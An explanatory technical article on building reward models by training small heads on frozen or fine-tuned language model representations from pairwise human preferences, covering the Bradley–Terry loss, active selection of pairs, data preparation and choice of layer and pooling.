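# Training small reward heads on language model representations from pairwise human preferences

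## How comparisons become a score

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the score. The higher the score, the more the response should please the people whose judgements trained the model. Developers build reward models for tasks where nobody can write a formula for a good answer, such as summarising a post or giving advice. They use the scores to pick among a language model's answers or to train the language model.

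In each training comparison, a person reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. That response is called the chosen response, and the other is the rejected response. Reward models for text usually start from a pretrained language model, which already turns text into useful internal vectors. Some developers retrain the whole model on the comparisons, while others leave it unchanged and train only a small function on top, called the head. The mathematics of the score is the same in both cases, but the head may have only a couple of thousand parameters, while the language model has billions.

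### Why people compare and do not grade

People are bad at scoring items directly, because a grader has to keep the same scale in mind from one item to the next, and two graders may give the same item a six and an eight. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's judgements of short video clips. They chose comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had the same problem with text, and found on synthetic tasks that comparisons were almost as useful as absolute scores.

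Comparisons can also make the learning problem easier. In one test, Christiano and colleagues used no human labels and trained the reward model on either the true numerical reward of each clip or only which of two clips had the higher reward. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the true rewards varied so much in size that they were hard to predict. On the Atari games, neither kind of label was consistently better.

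Language models that act as judges show a similar pattern. In *MENLO* (2025), a study of response quality in 47 languages, judges were more reliable when they scored two responses side by side than when they scored one at a time, with gains of up to 18 per cent in picking the better response. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), a judge scoring each candidate separately needed about seven calls per candidate to reach a fixed level of reliability on two traits of a piece of advice, while a judge comparing candidates needed 1.6. For general quality, though, two judges' separate scores already agreed fairly well. Comparing therefore probably helps most when a quality is hard to place on a scale, and less when people roughly agree on what each score means.

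A pairwise label records which response was preferred, but not how good either one was. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen response is often not a correct answer, only a better one than the alternative.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from "this one is better" to a number, nearly everyone uses an assumption that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose each item has a hidden positive strength, and a judge picks item A over item B with probability

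P(A over B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B).

Now write each strength as e raised to a score r, so that scores can take any value, positive or negative. Dividing top and bottom by the strength of A gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))) = σ(r_A − r_B),

where σ, the logistic function or sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Christiano and colleagues compare this with the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other.

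The probability form matters because people disagree. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the screened labellers agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time. A score can predict how often labellers will choose each response in a pair, even though no score could predict every label.

Training then looks for the scores that make the observed labels as probable as possible. Taking the logarithm and changing the sign turns this into a quantity to minimise. For one comparison the loss is

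loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

The difference inside the brackets is the margin. Training gradually adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss, which widens the margins.

| Margin | Predicted probability of the label | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |

A reward model that gives both responses the same score predicts a 50% chance that either one is preferred, and its loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Raising the preferred response's margin over the other from 1 to 2 lowers the loss by only about 0.19, while raising it from −2 to −1 lowers the loss by about 0.81, so the comparisons that the model gets wrong have the most influence on training.

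Under this assumption, if A beats B by a margin of 1 and B beats C by a margin of 1, then A must beat C by a margin of 2, and people should pick A over C 88 per cent of the time. If they prefer C to A, no set of scores fits. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states the general condition: exact scores exist only if the log odds of the preferences add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons, such as A to B to C and back to A. When the condition fails, the fitting procedure still returns scores, but they can reverse the ranking that people would give on careful reflection.

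Preferences can pass the test even when the labeller reads carelessly. A labeller who skims and systematically favours familiar formats or short answers produces preferences that a Bradley–Terry score can represent perfectly, but the score will then accurately model the effects of skimming.

### Only differences count

The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes neither the margins nor the loss. The amount added can also differ between prompts, because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt. If x is the prompt, y is the response and c(x) is any quantity that depends only on the prompt, then r(x, y) and r(x, y) + c(x) give the same margins, losses and rankings of the responses to each prompt.

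Suppose one reward model scores two answers to a cooking question 3 and 1, and two answers to a legal question −4 and −6. Another gives the cooking answers the same scores but the legal answers 12 and 10. Both models have the same loss on these comparisons, because the loss depends only on the difference between scores for the same prompt. Raw scores therefore can't be compared across prompts, and a 3 on one prompt and a −4 on another do not show that the first response is better. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes the same point about whole subjects. If the data compare poems with poems and code with code, but never a poem with a program, they provide no basis for comparing the two.

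The loss depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score turns a margin of 1 into a margin of 2 and raises the predicted preference from 73 per cent to 88 per cent, which increases the loss if people actually split 73 to 27. Although a single score of 1 has no definite meaning, a margin of 1 corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1.

Developers usually set the free constant by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that responses written by their labellers averaged zero. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues did the same with human-written reference summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). A single shift sets the overall average, but c(x) can still differ from prompt to prompt.

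### From text to a vector to a number

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes every token's vector, mixing in information from other tokens. The vector a layer computes for a token is called a hidden state. The version of GPT-2 that Ziegler and colleagues used has 36 layers, and each hidden state holds 1,280 numbers.

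A response of 200 tokens yields 200 hidden states at every layer, but the reward head computes a score from a single vector, called the embedding of the prompt and response. The standard choice is the hidden state of the last token at the last layer. Most current language models process text from left to right, so a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, and only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole response. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard recipe as discarding the outputs at all the other tokens, both in training and in use.

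The head turns the embedding into the score. In the standard design it is one linear layer, which multiplies each number in the embedding h by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

r = w · h + b.

The head on that GPT-2 has 1,280 weights and one constant, while the model below it has 774 million parameters. Researchers in language processing have long adapted pretrained models by fitting a new last layer. In *Foundations of Large Language Models*, Xiao and Zhu (2026) describe doing this with classifiers, replacing the layer that sorted sentences into positive and negative with a new one for the next task and training on labelled examples.

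With a linear head the margin takes a simple form:

margin = w · (h_chosen − h_rejected).

The constant b cancels because it is added to both scores. This leaves the difference vector, the embedding of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Any part of the embedding that depends only on the prompt also cancels, because it is the same for both responses. If the embeddings stay fixed, fitting the head is ordinary logistic regression on these difference vectors.

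### Three amounts of training

The language model underneath the head is the backbone, and the designer has to decide how much of it to change.

Freezing the backbone and training only the head takes the least compute. *OR Else* (2026) does this with Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with roughly a billion parameters. The head is a small network with one intermediate layer and about a million parameters, compared with about two thousand for a linear head. After three passes through 8,000 comparisons, the reward model gave the chosen response the higher score in 60 to 61 per cent of them. That is a poor result, particularly because the model had trained on these same comparisons. But it is weak evidence against frozen backbones in general, because it comes from one small backbone that was also compressed to four bits per parameter.

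LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a middle course between training only the head and training the whole model. Most of a language model's parameters are in large weight matrices. LoRA leaves these unchanged and adds to each one the product of two thin matrices. Training adjusts only the thin matrices and the head. For a matrix of 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, which has about 4.2 million entries, an addition of rank 8 needs two matrices of 2,048 by 8. Together they have 32,768 entries, less than 1% of the original number. Unlike a head alone, LoRA changes the hidden states, so the embedding can gain information that is needed to predict the comparisons and that the original embedding lacked. An adapter is any small trained part added to a frozen backbone, whether a head or LoRA matrices.

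The last option is to train the backbone along with the head. *CRISP* (2026), which deals with cultural propriety, does this with two Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. It applies a randomly initialized linear head to the last token's hidden state.

With a frozen backbone, the embedding of a given response never changes, so a developer can compute it once, store it and try out many heads in seconds. If training also updates the backbone, the developer has to run every text through the model again on every pass.

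### What the score is for

The most direct use of the score is to rank several responses to one prompt. In best-of-n sampling, the policy (the language model that writes the responses) produces n responses, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. If pushed too far, either method raises the score while true quality falls, so developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. In principle, the free term c(x) doesn't harm either use. It adds the same amount to the score of every response to a given prompt, so it doesn't change which of the n responses scores highest or which policy does best.

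By contrast, a developer who filters a large pool of responses to many prompts for the best 30 per cent has to compare scores across prompts, and the loss does not guarantee that those comparisons are valid. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how much this matters, using 378 prompts with four responses each, all rated by humans for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Six reward models each selected the top 30 per cent of responses by raw score. The selected responses had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection and 3.73 for selection by the human ratings themselves.

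Raw scores carry some information across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted from each score the average score of other responses to the same prompt, which leaves every ranking within a prompt unchanged. The selections got worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, and the three models trained on pairwise preferences lost 0.15 to 0.33. Raw scores probably carry this information because one set of weights scores all prompts, so features that mark a good answer to one question also raise the score on another. The loss allows any offset c(x) for each prompt, but training does not push the scores toward an arbitrary one.

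The information is still incomplete. The models' selections fell short of the ideal mostly because they took too many responses from some prompts and too few from others, and very little because they misordered responses within a prompt. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small models to match both the average rating of the responses to each prompt and the differences between them, the selected set was 0.18 points better than with Bradley–Terry training. Collecting some ratings is probably worthwhile if the main goal is filtering.

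### From video clips to InstructGPT

Earlier systems such as TAMER, which Lambert describes, had people score an agent's actions one at a time. Christiano and colleagues replaced the scores with comparisons and the simple learners with deep networks. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2019, adding a randomly initialised linear layer to GPT-2's final embedding and asking people to pick the best of four continuations. About 5,000 such choices were enough to change the style of the text, but summarisation models trained with 60,000 mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Stiennon and colleagues then monitored their labellers much more closely and collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries. People preferred the summaries from their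 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written references 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a supervised model ten times its size. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from summaries to the full range of prompts that customers typed into OpenAI's interface. Their labellers ranked four to nine responses at a time, giving between 6 and 36 comparisons per prompt, and they trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model on these comparisons. The policies they trained against it, called InstructGPT, became the template for ChatGPT. Labellers preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion.

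## Choosing and preparing the comparisons

A developer collects comparisons by sampling prompts, generating responses, choosing which pairs to label, getting the labels, and removing comparisons that would not help. With a frozen backbone and a linear head, the head learns only from the difference between the two responses' representations in each pair, so every step is a way of choosing these difference vectors.

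### Prompts and responses

The prompts should resemble those the reward model will be used on, since comparisons of summaries don't show which legal advice people prefer. The responses can come from the policy alone or from many models. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) drew 100 responses per prompt from one small model, Gemini Nano. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) used 30 open-weight models from 12 families and instructed each to aim for helpfulness, truthfulness or honesty, chosen at random. Responses from many models cover a wider range of quality, but they may not include the particular mistakes the policy makes.

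Most candidate pairs never get a label, so the developer needs a way to choose which ones to label. Ten responses to one prompt make 45 possible pairs. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) sampled 500 prompts in each round of labelling, giving 22,500 candidate pairs, and labelled between 125 and 1,000 of them.

### Choosing pairs actively

The simplest way to choose pairs for labeling is at random. In active selection, the developer uses the current head to choose the next batch of pairs, labels them, refits the head and repeats.

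A useful pair has an uncertain outcome and two responses that differ a lot. As an example of a predictable outcome, Shen and colleagues give a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is. Labeling two responses that differ by one comma is also wasteful, because even a perfectly reliable label would teach the head only about commas.

Statisticians measure both properties at once with the Fisher information. For a linear head, one pair contributes

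information = p(1 − p) · d dᵀ,

where d is the difference vector and p is the current head's probability that the first response wins. The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when the outcome is a coin flip, and it is close to zero when the outcome is a foregone conclusion. The matrix d dᵀ holds the products of every two entries of d, and it is large in the directions in which the two responses differ. Adding up the contributions of all labelled pairs gives the information matrix. Its inverse approximates the covariance of the head's weights, which measures how far the weights could still be from their true values.

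D-optimal design picks the pairs that maximize the determinant of the information matrix. The plausible values of the weights form an ellipsoid around the current estimate, and a larger determinant makes its volume smaller.

Take a head with only two weights, currently estimated at (1, 0). Suppose that the pairs labelled so far have produced an information matrix with 4 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its determinant is 4. The standard error is 0.5 for the first weight and 1 for the second, so the head knows less about the second. There are three candidates for the next label:

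| Pair | Difference vector | Margin | p(1 − p) | Determinant after labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 0) | 6 | 0.002 | 4.09 |
| B | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.248 | 4.05 |
| C | (1, 2) | 1 | 0.197 | 7.34 |

The last column uses a standard identity, by which labelling a new pair multiplies the determinant of the information matrix by 1 + p(1 − p) · dᵀI⁻¹d, where I is the matrix before labelling. For pair C, dᵀI⁻¹d is 1²/4 + 2²/1 = 4.25, so the multiplier is 1 + 0.197 × 4.25 = 1.84. A label for C cuts the standard error of the second weight from 1 to 0.76 and the area of the ellipse by 26 per cent. A label for A or B cuts the area by at most about 1 per cent.

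With a simpler rule, a developer could choose the wrong pair here. Always labelling the pair with the most uncertain outcome would mean choosing B, whose two responses are nearly the same. Looking for the longest difference vector would mean choosing A, where the current head already gives the first response a 99.8 per cent chance of winning.

In practice the developer chooses a batch of pairs, and there are too many possible batches to check them all. For each pair, Shen and colleagues calculate how much the determinant would fall if that pair counted slightly less, and they keep the pairs with the largest effect. Their heads were small networks with three hidden layers, so they applied the formula to the output of the last hidden layer, after which the head is linear.

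### How many labels active selection saves

Shen and colleagues compared eight rules for selecting pairs to label, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts and embeddings from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Published reward models stood in for the human labellers. Heads trained on pairs chosen by D-optimal design, or by a version of it that also counts the pairs already labelled, ranked unseen responses most accurately and chose the best responses in best-of-500 sampling. Their results also varied less between runs than those from the other rules. Small batches with frequent refitting worked better than large ones. Refitting is fast with stored embeddings, taking a few minutes for a head on 10,000 labels.

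They also let the rules pair responses to different prompts, and the heads learned faster in most cases. Unlike ordinary comparisons, these pairs provide evidence about the offset c(x) between prompts. The gain might be smaller with human labellers, because a reward model can easily score a recipe against a legal opinion, but a person may not understand what they are being asked to compare.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that D-optimal design has the wrong target. To order two responses correctly, a head needs only the sign of the margin. Their rule therefore computes a confidence interval for each pair's margin and picks the pair with the largest value of

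remaining uncertainty = half the width of the interval − |margin|.

This is positive only if the interval contains zero, which means that the order of the two responses is still open.

The two rules can choose different pairs late in the labelling. Suppose the two-weight head has now seen many more pairs, and both diagonal entries of its information matrix are 40. One remaining pair has difference vector (2, 0) and a margin of 2, with an interval of two standard errors either way from 1.37 to 2.63. Another has difference vector (0.1, 0.5) and a margin of 0.1, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.26. D-optimal design chooses the first pair because it raises the determinant by 1.05 per cent, compared with 0.16 per cent for the second. Zhao and Jun's rule chooses the second pair, because the first pair's interval excludes zero and so its order is already settled.

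In theory the difference can be large. Zhao and Jun consider d separate margins, all equal to 1 except for one small margin ε. A rule that always measures whatever is most uncertain needs on the order of d/ε² labels, because it measures the easy margins as often as the hard one. Their rule needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 margins and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

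The measured gains are more modest. Zhao and Jun fitted a linear head on a frozen Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, choosing 50 comparisons at a time from Anthropic's human-labelled data. Their rule gave the most accurate heads on average over 50 runs. D-optimal design did well early but then improved little, as the example suggests. They also used each head to choose the best of eight responses and scored the choices with two large reward models. Their rule beat all five alternatives, but its lead over D-optimal design was among the smaller ones, and some of the confidence intervals included zero. This study and the one by Shen and colleagues both present their results as learning curves, so the number of labels saved depends on how accurate a head the developer wants.

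Dwaracherla and colleagues trained ten small heads on a frozen Gemini Nano and treated disagreement among the heads as uncertainty. For each prompt, they picked two heads at random and compared the response each head scored highest, a rule called double Thompson sampling. With about 3,000 pairs chosen this way, they matched the performance of 30,000 randomly drawn pairs. They took the labels from a simulator built on the larger Gemini Pro and measured performance by best-of-100 sampling with the same heads that had chosen the pairs.

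Melikidze and colleagues found that the same rule did worse than random selection when they used it to build a dataset for training other models. Their pipeline also uses an ensemble of small heads on a frozen backbone to choose the pairs, and a language model supplies the labels. They then trained a reward model and a policy, each with 8 billion parameters, on each dataset. They trained the policy with direct preference optimisation, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The table gives the improvement in benchmark score over the untrained model.

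| How the pair was chosen | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain outcome across the ensemble (InfoMax) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two likely best responses (double Thompson sampling) | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| A likely best and a likely worst response (DRTS) | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |

For policies, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen with DRTS or DeltaUCB beat 60,000 chosen at random, which is the basis for the paper's claim of one-sixth of the data. Reward models needed about 40,000 comparisons to match the full dataset, about a third fewer, and random selection did well. InfoMax, the rule in the table most similar in approach to D-optimal design, beat random selection for reward models by 0.019, but Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 as noise.

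Double Thompson sampling probably did well in one study and badly in the other because it compares two strong responses. Such pairs are useful for training a head to find the best of 100 responses, but they include too few bad responses for a reward model that must recognise those as well. The success of large gaps is harder to reconcile with the chess example. One likely reason is that judges make fewer mistakes on clear-cut pairs. Another is that Melikidze and colleagues retrained whole models, whereas the Fisher information above describes a linear head on fixed embeddings. Their method reduces labelling but not response generation, since all 30 models have to answer every prompt first.

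The choice of rule can decide whether active selection helps. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, trained small reward networks to judge simulated movements, such as those of a walking robot, from 60 comparisons per task. They tested five ways of estimating uncertainty, including their own, PreferenceEKF, with three selection rules. Only the rule that picks the comparison expected to reveal most about the network's parameters did at least as well as random selection for all five methods. On average, PreferenceEKF matched or beat the other four methods, even with randomly selected comparisons. Most of the labels were synthetic, and when Zhou and Biyik used labels from crowd workers, none of the methods predicted them well.

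Random selection is therefore the baseline for a reward head. A developer with stored embeddings can easily check whether D-optimal selection does better by labelling a random batch and a D-optimal batch of the same size, training a head on each, and testing both heads on the same randomly chosen comparisons. Active selection is most likely to help when only a few hundred comparisons can be labelled and each one needs an expert.

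### Turning rankings into pairs

A labeller who has read four responses to a prompt can rank all of them with little extra reading. Pairing each of K responses with the K − 1 others counts every pair twice, so a ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had people rank four to nine responses to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfit in a single pass. With nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs, so the model trained on the same text eight times during that pass. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch and averaging their losses, so that the model made one update from all of them. Averaging also stops a prompt with 36 pairs from counting six times as much as a prompt with 6. Grouping the pairs saves computation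 too, because the model processes each of the nine responses once, instead of processing 72 texts for 36 separate pairs.

The saving in computation disappears with a frozen backbone, since the developer computes each embedding only once anyway. The overlap between the pairs remains. If a labeller ranks A above B above C, the difference vector for A and C is the sum of the other two:

h_A − h_C = (h_A − h_B) + (h_B − h_C).

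Nine responses to one prompt give 36 pairs, but the difference vectors for those pairs span at most eight independent directions. The labels also overlap. Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking carries at most 18.5 bits of information, about half of what 36 unrelated yes-or-no labels could carry. A dataset of 36,000 comparisons from 1,000 prompts therefore contains much less information than 36,000 independent comparisons could, and all the pairs from one prompt belong together in either the training set or the test set.

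Rankings also hide cyclic preferences, where a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can fit such a cycle, but a person ranking the three responses has no way to record it, so the ranking looks compatible with a single score even when the preferences are not.

### Ties, duplicates and contradictory labels

Ouyang and colleagues encouraged their labellers to mark ties between responses of similar quality, then dropped the tied pairs before training. This is the usual treatment, and it is better than making people choose, which turns a tie into a random label. But dropping ties discards the information that the two scores should be close. A developer who wants to keep that information can enter each tied pair twice, with opposite labels at half weight each, so that the combined loss is lowest when the two scores are equal.

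A pair of identical responses neither helps nor harms training, because the difference vector is zero and the weights have no effect on the loss. Duplicate copies of a comparison make it count more in training, so the developer should delete them unless they record separate judgements by different people.

Duplicates shared by the training and test data do the most damage, because they make a reward model look better than it is. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* that RLAIF-V, a public set of comparisons about images, overlaps with 326 of the 1,247 items in VL-RewardBench, a common test. Models fine-tuned on RLAIF-V got 80 per cent of those 326 items right, while models that had never seen the data got 60 to 64 per cent. The lead disappeared on the other 921 items. To catch resized or recompressed copies, Li and colleagues reduced each image to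 a 256-bit fingerprint and flagged any two images whose fingerprints differed in ten bits or fewer.

Contradictory labels need more care, because many of them reflect honest disagreement. Dwaracherla and colleagues built a simulator to imitate a pool of human raters, and two labels it gave for the same pair agreed only about 62 per cent of the time. Collecting two labels per pair from such a pool and deleting the contradictions would remove about 38 per cent of the pairs, mostly the close ones, which are often the most informative.

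When people disagree about a pair, keeping every label works better than taking a majority vote. If three people prefer A and one prefers B, the Bradley–Terry loss for that pair is lowest at a margin of log 3, or about 1.1, which corresponds to a 75 per cent preference for A. A majority vote would reduce the four labels to one, and training would then push the margin up without limit. Deleting contradictory labels makes sense when they have a mechanical cause, such as a labeller who always clicks on the left or a file with two columns swapped. Labels that are simply wrong need different remedies.

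### The pairs decide what the head learns

Li and colleagues built all their pairs without human preference labels. The chosen response is a caption that a person wrote for an image, and the rejected response is usually a copy with one fact changed, such as a red fence described as blue. Other rejected captions have their sentences shuffled or their ending replaced with the end of another image's caption, and a small share were written for a different image. A program can produce 22,000 such pairs in ten seconds on one processor core.

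The reward model is a linear head on a frozen Qwen3-VL, a language model that also reads images. The embedding is the average of the hidden states over all the tokens of the response, and for the smallest backbone, with 2 billion parameters, the head has 2,048 weights. Training handles eight pairs at a time and compares every chosen caption with every rejected one:

loss = (1/B²) Σᵢ Σⱼ −log σ(β(sᵢ⁺ − sⱼ⁻)),

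where B = 8 is the number of pairs, sᵢ⁺ is the score of the i-th chosen caption, sⱼ⁻ is the score of the j-th rejected one, and β = 0.1 sets the scale. Of the 64 terms, 8 compare a caption with its own altered copy and 56 compare captions of different images. The 56 cross terms tie the scores of different prompts together, which removes the free offset c(x) that ordinary comparisons leave open.

If training also includes a penalty of strength λ on the squared size of the weights, there is exactly one best head, and it satisfies

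w = (β/λ) · average of σ(−β w·d) d.

The factor σ(−β w·d) is the probability that the head still assigns to the wrong order. The head's weights are therefore an average of the difference vectors, in which pairs with a higher probability of the wrong order count more. Training on different pairs therefore gives a different head. The optimiser that Li and colleagues used does not solve exactly this problem, but their results are consistent with this. They tried 540 combinations of learning rate, β and penalty, and choosing among them changed benchmark accuracy by 0.03 of a percentage point. The layer and the pairs were the only choices that mattered much.

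To choose the layer, they trained a quick head on the hidden states of every layer and compared the heads on a labelled benchmark, the only place where they used human preferences. The best layer was always below the top one, by 4 layers in the 2-billion-parameter model, 6 in the 4-billion model, and 12 in the 8- and 32-billion models and in GLM-4.1V-9B, a model from another family. Several neighbouring layers did about equally well, so the exact choice matters little. In a full training run on the 4-billion model, the chosen layer beat the last one by 5.8 points. The quick test also favoured using the last token's hidden state over the average for three of the four Qwen models, but in a full run the last token did 7.5 points worse.

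With the layer fixed, the largest head got 72.4 per cent of VL-RewardBench right, against 65.8 per cent for GPT-4o, a general model from 2024. On another benchmark, the head scored 59.9 per cent, while its own 32-billion-parameter backbone scored 64.6 per cent when Li and colleagues asked it to write out a judgement. The head needs only one pass over each response and generates no text, so it takes much less compute to run.

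Heads trained on a frozen backbone also learned more from altered captions than from curated comparisons. With 15,000 pairs of each kind, the head trained on altered captions was 3 to 4 points more accurate on one benchmark than a head trained on RLAIF-V, and 2 to 5 points more accurate on another, though the captions were 2.4 times as long. The result holds only for frozen backbones. When Li and colleagues trained the whole 2-billion-parameter model on the RLAIF-V pairs, it overtook the caption head on the first benchmark. The curated pairs evidently contain useful information that a linear head cannot extract from the existing embeddings.

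Rejected captions taken only from other images failed. In a run that trained the whole model, they led to 99 per cent accuracy on pairs of the same kind and a benchmark score slightly below that of the untrained model. A small calculation shows why. Suppose that a share η of all captions is correct, whatever the topic. If the rejected captions are captions of random other images, the best possible score for a correct caption on topic t is

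log [p(t | image) · η / (p(t) · η)] = log [p(t | image) / p(t)].

The quality term η cancels, as does 1 − η for an incorrect caption. The score therefore measures whether the caption is on topic, so an accurate caption and an inaccurate one about the same horses score the same. With altered copies, the two captions share a topic and differ only in correctness, so the best margin is log [η/(1 − η)], or about 2.2 if 90 per cent of the original captions are correct.

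Li and colleagues trained a head to prefer human-written captions to model-written captions of the same images. It scored 36 per cent on a benchmark where random guessing scores 50, and it picked captions with more errors than a random choice would. The head had learned to recognise human authorship, the most consistent difference between the preferred and rejected captions.

Pairs that look clean can still differ in unwanted ways. Most of the alterations keep a caption's length the same, but the cross terms compare captions of different lengths, and the loss doesn't force the head to ignore length. On a set of safety questions where length happened to correlate with the right answer, the head on the 2-billion-parameter model scored 99.8 per cent and the head on the 8-billion-parameter model scored 18.7 per cent. One head had come to favour short responses and the other long ones.

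A benchmark may not show such differences. Li and colleagues sorted the altered captions by how much each change lowered the score from CLIP, an older model that measures how well a text matches an image. They trained one head on the quarter with the largest drops and another on the quarter with the smallest. The two heads scored almost the same on the main benchmark, at 59.7 and 60.3 per cent. The second head was better at judging hallucination (describing things that are not in the image), with 78.4 per cent against 72.0, but worse on reasoning questions, with 56.8 against 63.4. Part of this difference may come from where the change falls in the caption, because CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens and in 43 per cent of the pairs the change came later.

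The altered captions were still a poor match for the comparisons a reward model has to make in use. The heads ranked a caption above a copy with one planted error at least 93 per cent of the time. But when they picked from 16 captions a policy had written for the same image, their picks contained no fewer hallucinations than the policy's default caption. Real captions differ in many ways at once, and a policy's errors may not resemble planted ones such as a swapped colour.

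Li and colleagues changed only the training pairs. They sorted the policy's own responses into right and wrong with simple automatic checks, then trained the head on 3,462 pairs, each with one right and one wrong response to the same prompt. When this head chose among 16 captions, the share that mentioned an absent object was 5.1 points lower than with the policy's default, and 4.1 points lower on a set of captioning prompts left out of training. The same method worked for generated images. The new head raised the share that passed an automatic check by 5.4 points over random choice, while a head trained on altered captions lowered it by 6.5 points.

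The retrained head's score on VL-RewardBench fell from 67.9 to 61.5 per cent. About 70 per cent of its training pairs were questions with a definite answer, so it had little training on the other kinds of judgement in the benchmark. The caption result is also limited, because the same check labelled the training captions and measured the gain. That check detects only mentions of objects that are absent from the image, so a caption can pass with a wrong colour or number.

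## Choosing the representation and how much of the model to train

A linear head can only reweight the numbers in the embedding. If a correct answer and a plausible wrong one have nearly the same embedding, more comparisons won't help the head separate them, and the developer has to change the embedding. With a frozen backbone, the developer can take hidden states from a different layer, combine them across tokens differently or rescale the numbers. The developer can also train the backbone, but this takes far more computing time and, with few comparisons, can make the reward model worse on unfamiliar prompts.

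### Which layer

The last layer is the standard choice, but it mainly serves to predict the next token, so its hidden states may have lost information about the whole response that earlier layers still contain. That would explain why the best layers for Li and colleagues' heads all came before the last one.

In *DiT-Reward*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in an image generator. They built a reward model on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which has about 8 billion parameters and 38 transformer layers. To score an image, they converted it to the generator's internal format, added a little noise because the generator was trained on noisy images, and ran it through the layers with the prompt. They then averaged the hidden states over all positions in the image. They kept the generator frozen, trained a separate small head on each layer, and tested each head on HPDv3, a set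 of human comparisons of generated images. Accuracy rose from 58.7 per cent at layer 0 to 72.0 per cent at layer 24, then declined over the final layers.

Combining layers helped much less than choosing a good one. The best pair of layers that Yang, Ma and colleagues report reached 72.7 per cent. The two layers came from different depths, which makes sense because neighbouring layers hold nearly the same information. The average similarity of the hidden states was about 0.94 within a group of neighbouring layers and 0.71 to 0.75 between groups.

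One pass through the backbone produces the hidden states of every layer, so testing all the layers takes little more computation than testing one. Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, has 36 layers and 2,560 numbers in each hidden state. At two bytes per number, one vector per layer takes 184 kilobytes per response, or 3.7 gigabytes for 10,000 comparisons. Storing vectors for every token of 200-token responses would take 737 gigabytes, so it is better to decide how to combine them before storing anything. The developer should choose the layer using comparisons separate from the test set, because the highest of 36 accuracies is partly due to luck.

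### Which tokens

In a chat model, the last token is normally a marker that ends the assistant's turn. Its hidden state can reflect the whole response, but pretraining did not specifically train it to summarise quality. Averaging the hidden states over the response uses every token but dilutes local faults. If a false date changes the hidden states of 10 tokens out of 200 by a vector v each, the average changes by only v/20.

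Li and colleagues got better results from the average. *IntelliAsk* (Sharma, Vats and colleagues, 2026) took an intermediate approach, combining the hidden states of the last 50 tokens to score the questions that peer reviewers ask about scientific papers. Experts marked 572 questions yes or no on three criteria: whether the question took effort, cited evidence and engaged with the paper's content. The heads learned from these labels rather than from comparisons, but the choice of embedding is the same. The backbone was gpt-oss-20b, an open model with about 20 billion parameters. The table gives the average accuracy over the three criteria, in per cent.

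| Head | Backbone | No pooling | Last 50 tokens | Last 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | Frozen | 62 | 65 | – |
| Small network | Trained | 63 | 67 | 66 |
| Transformer | Frozen | 69 | 72 | 71 |
| Transformer | Trained | 70 | 73 | 72 |

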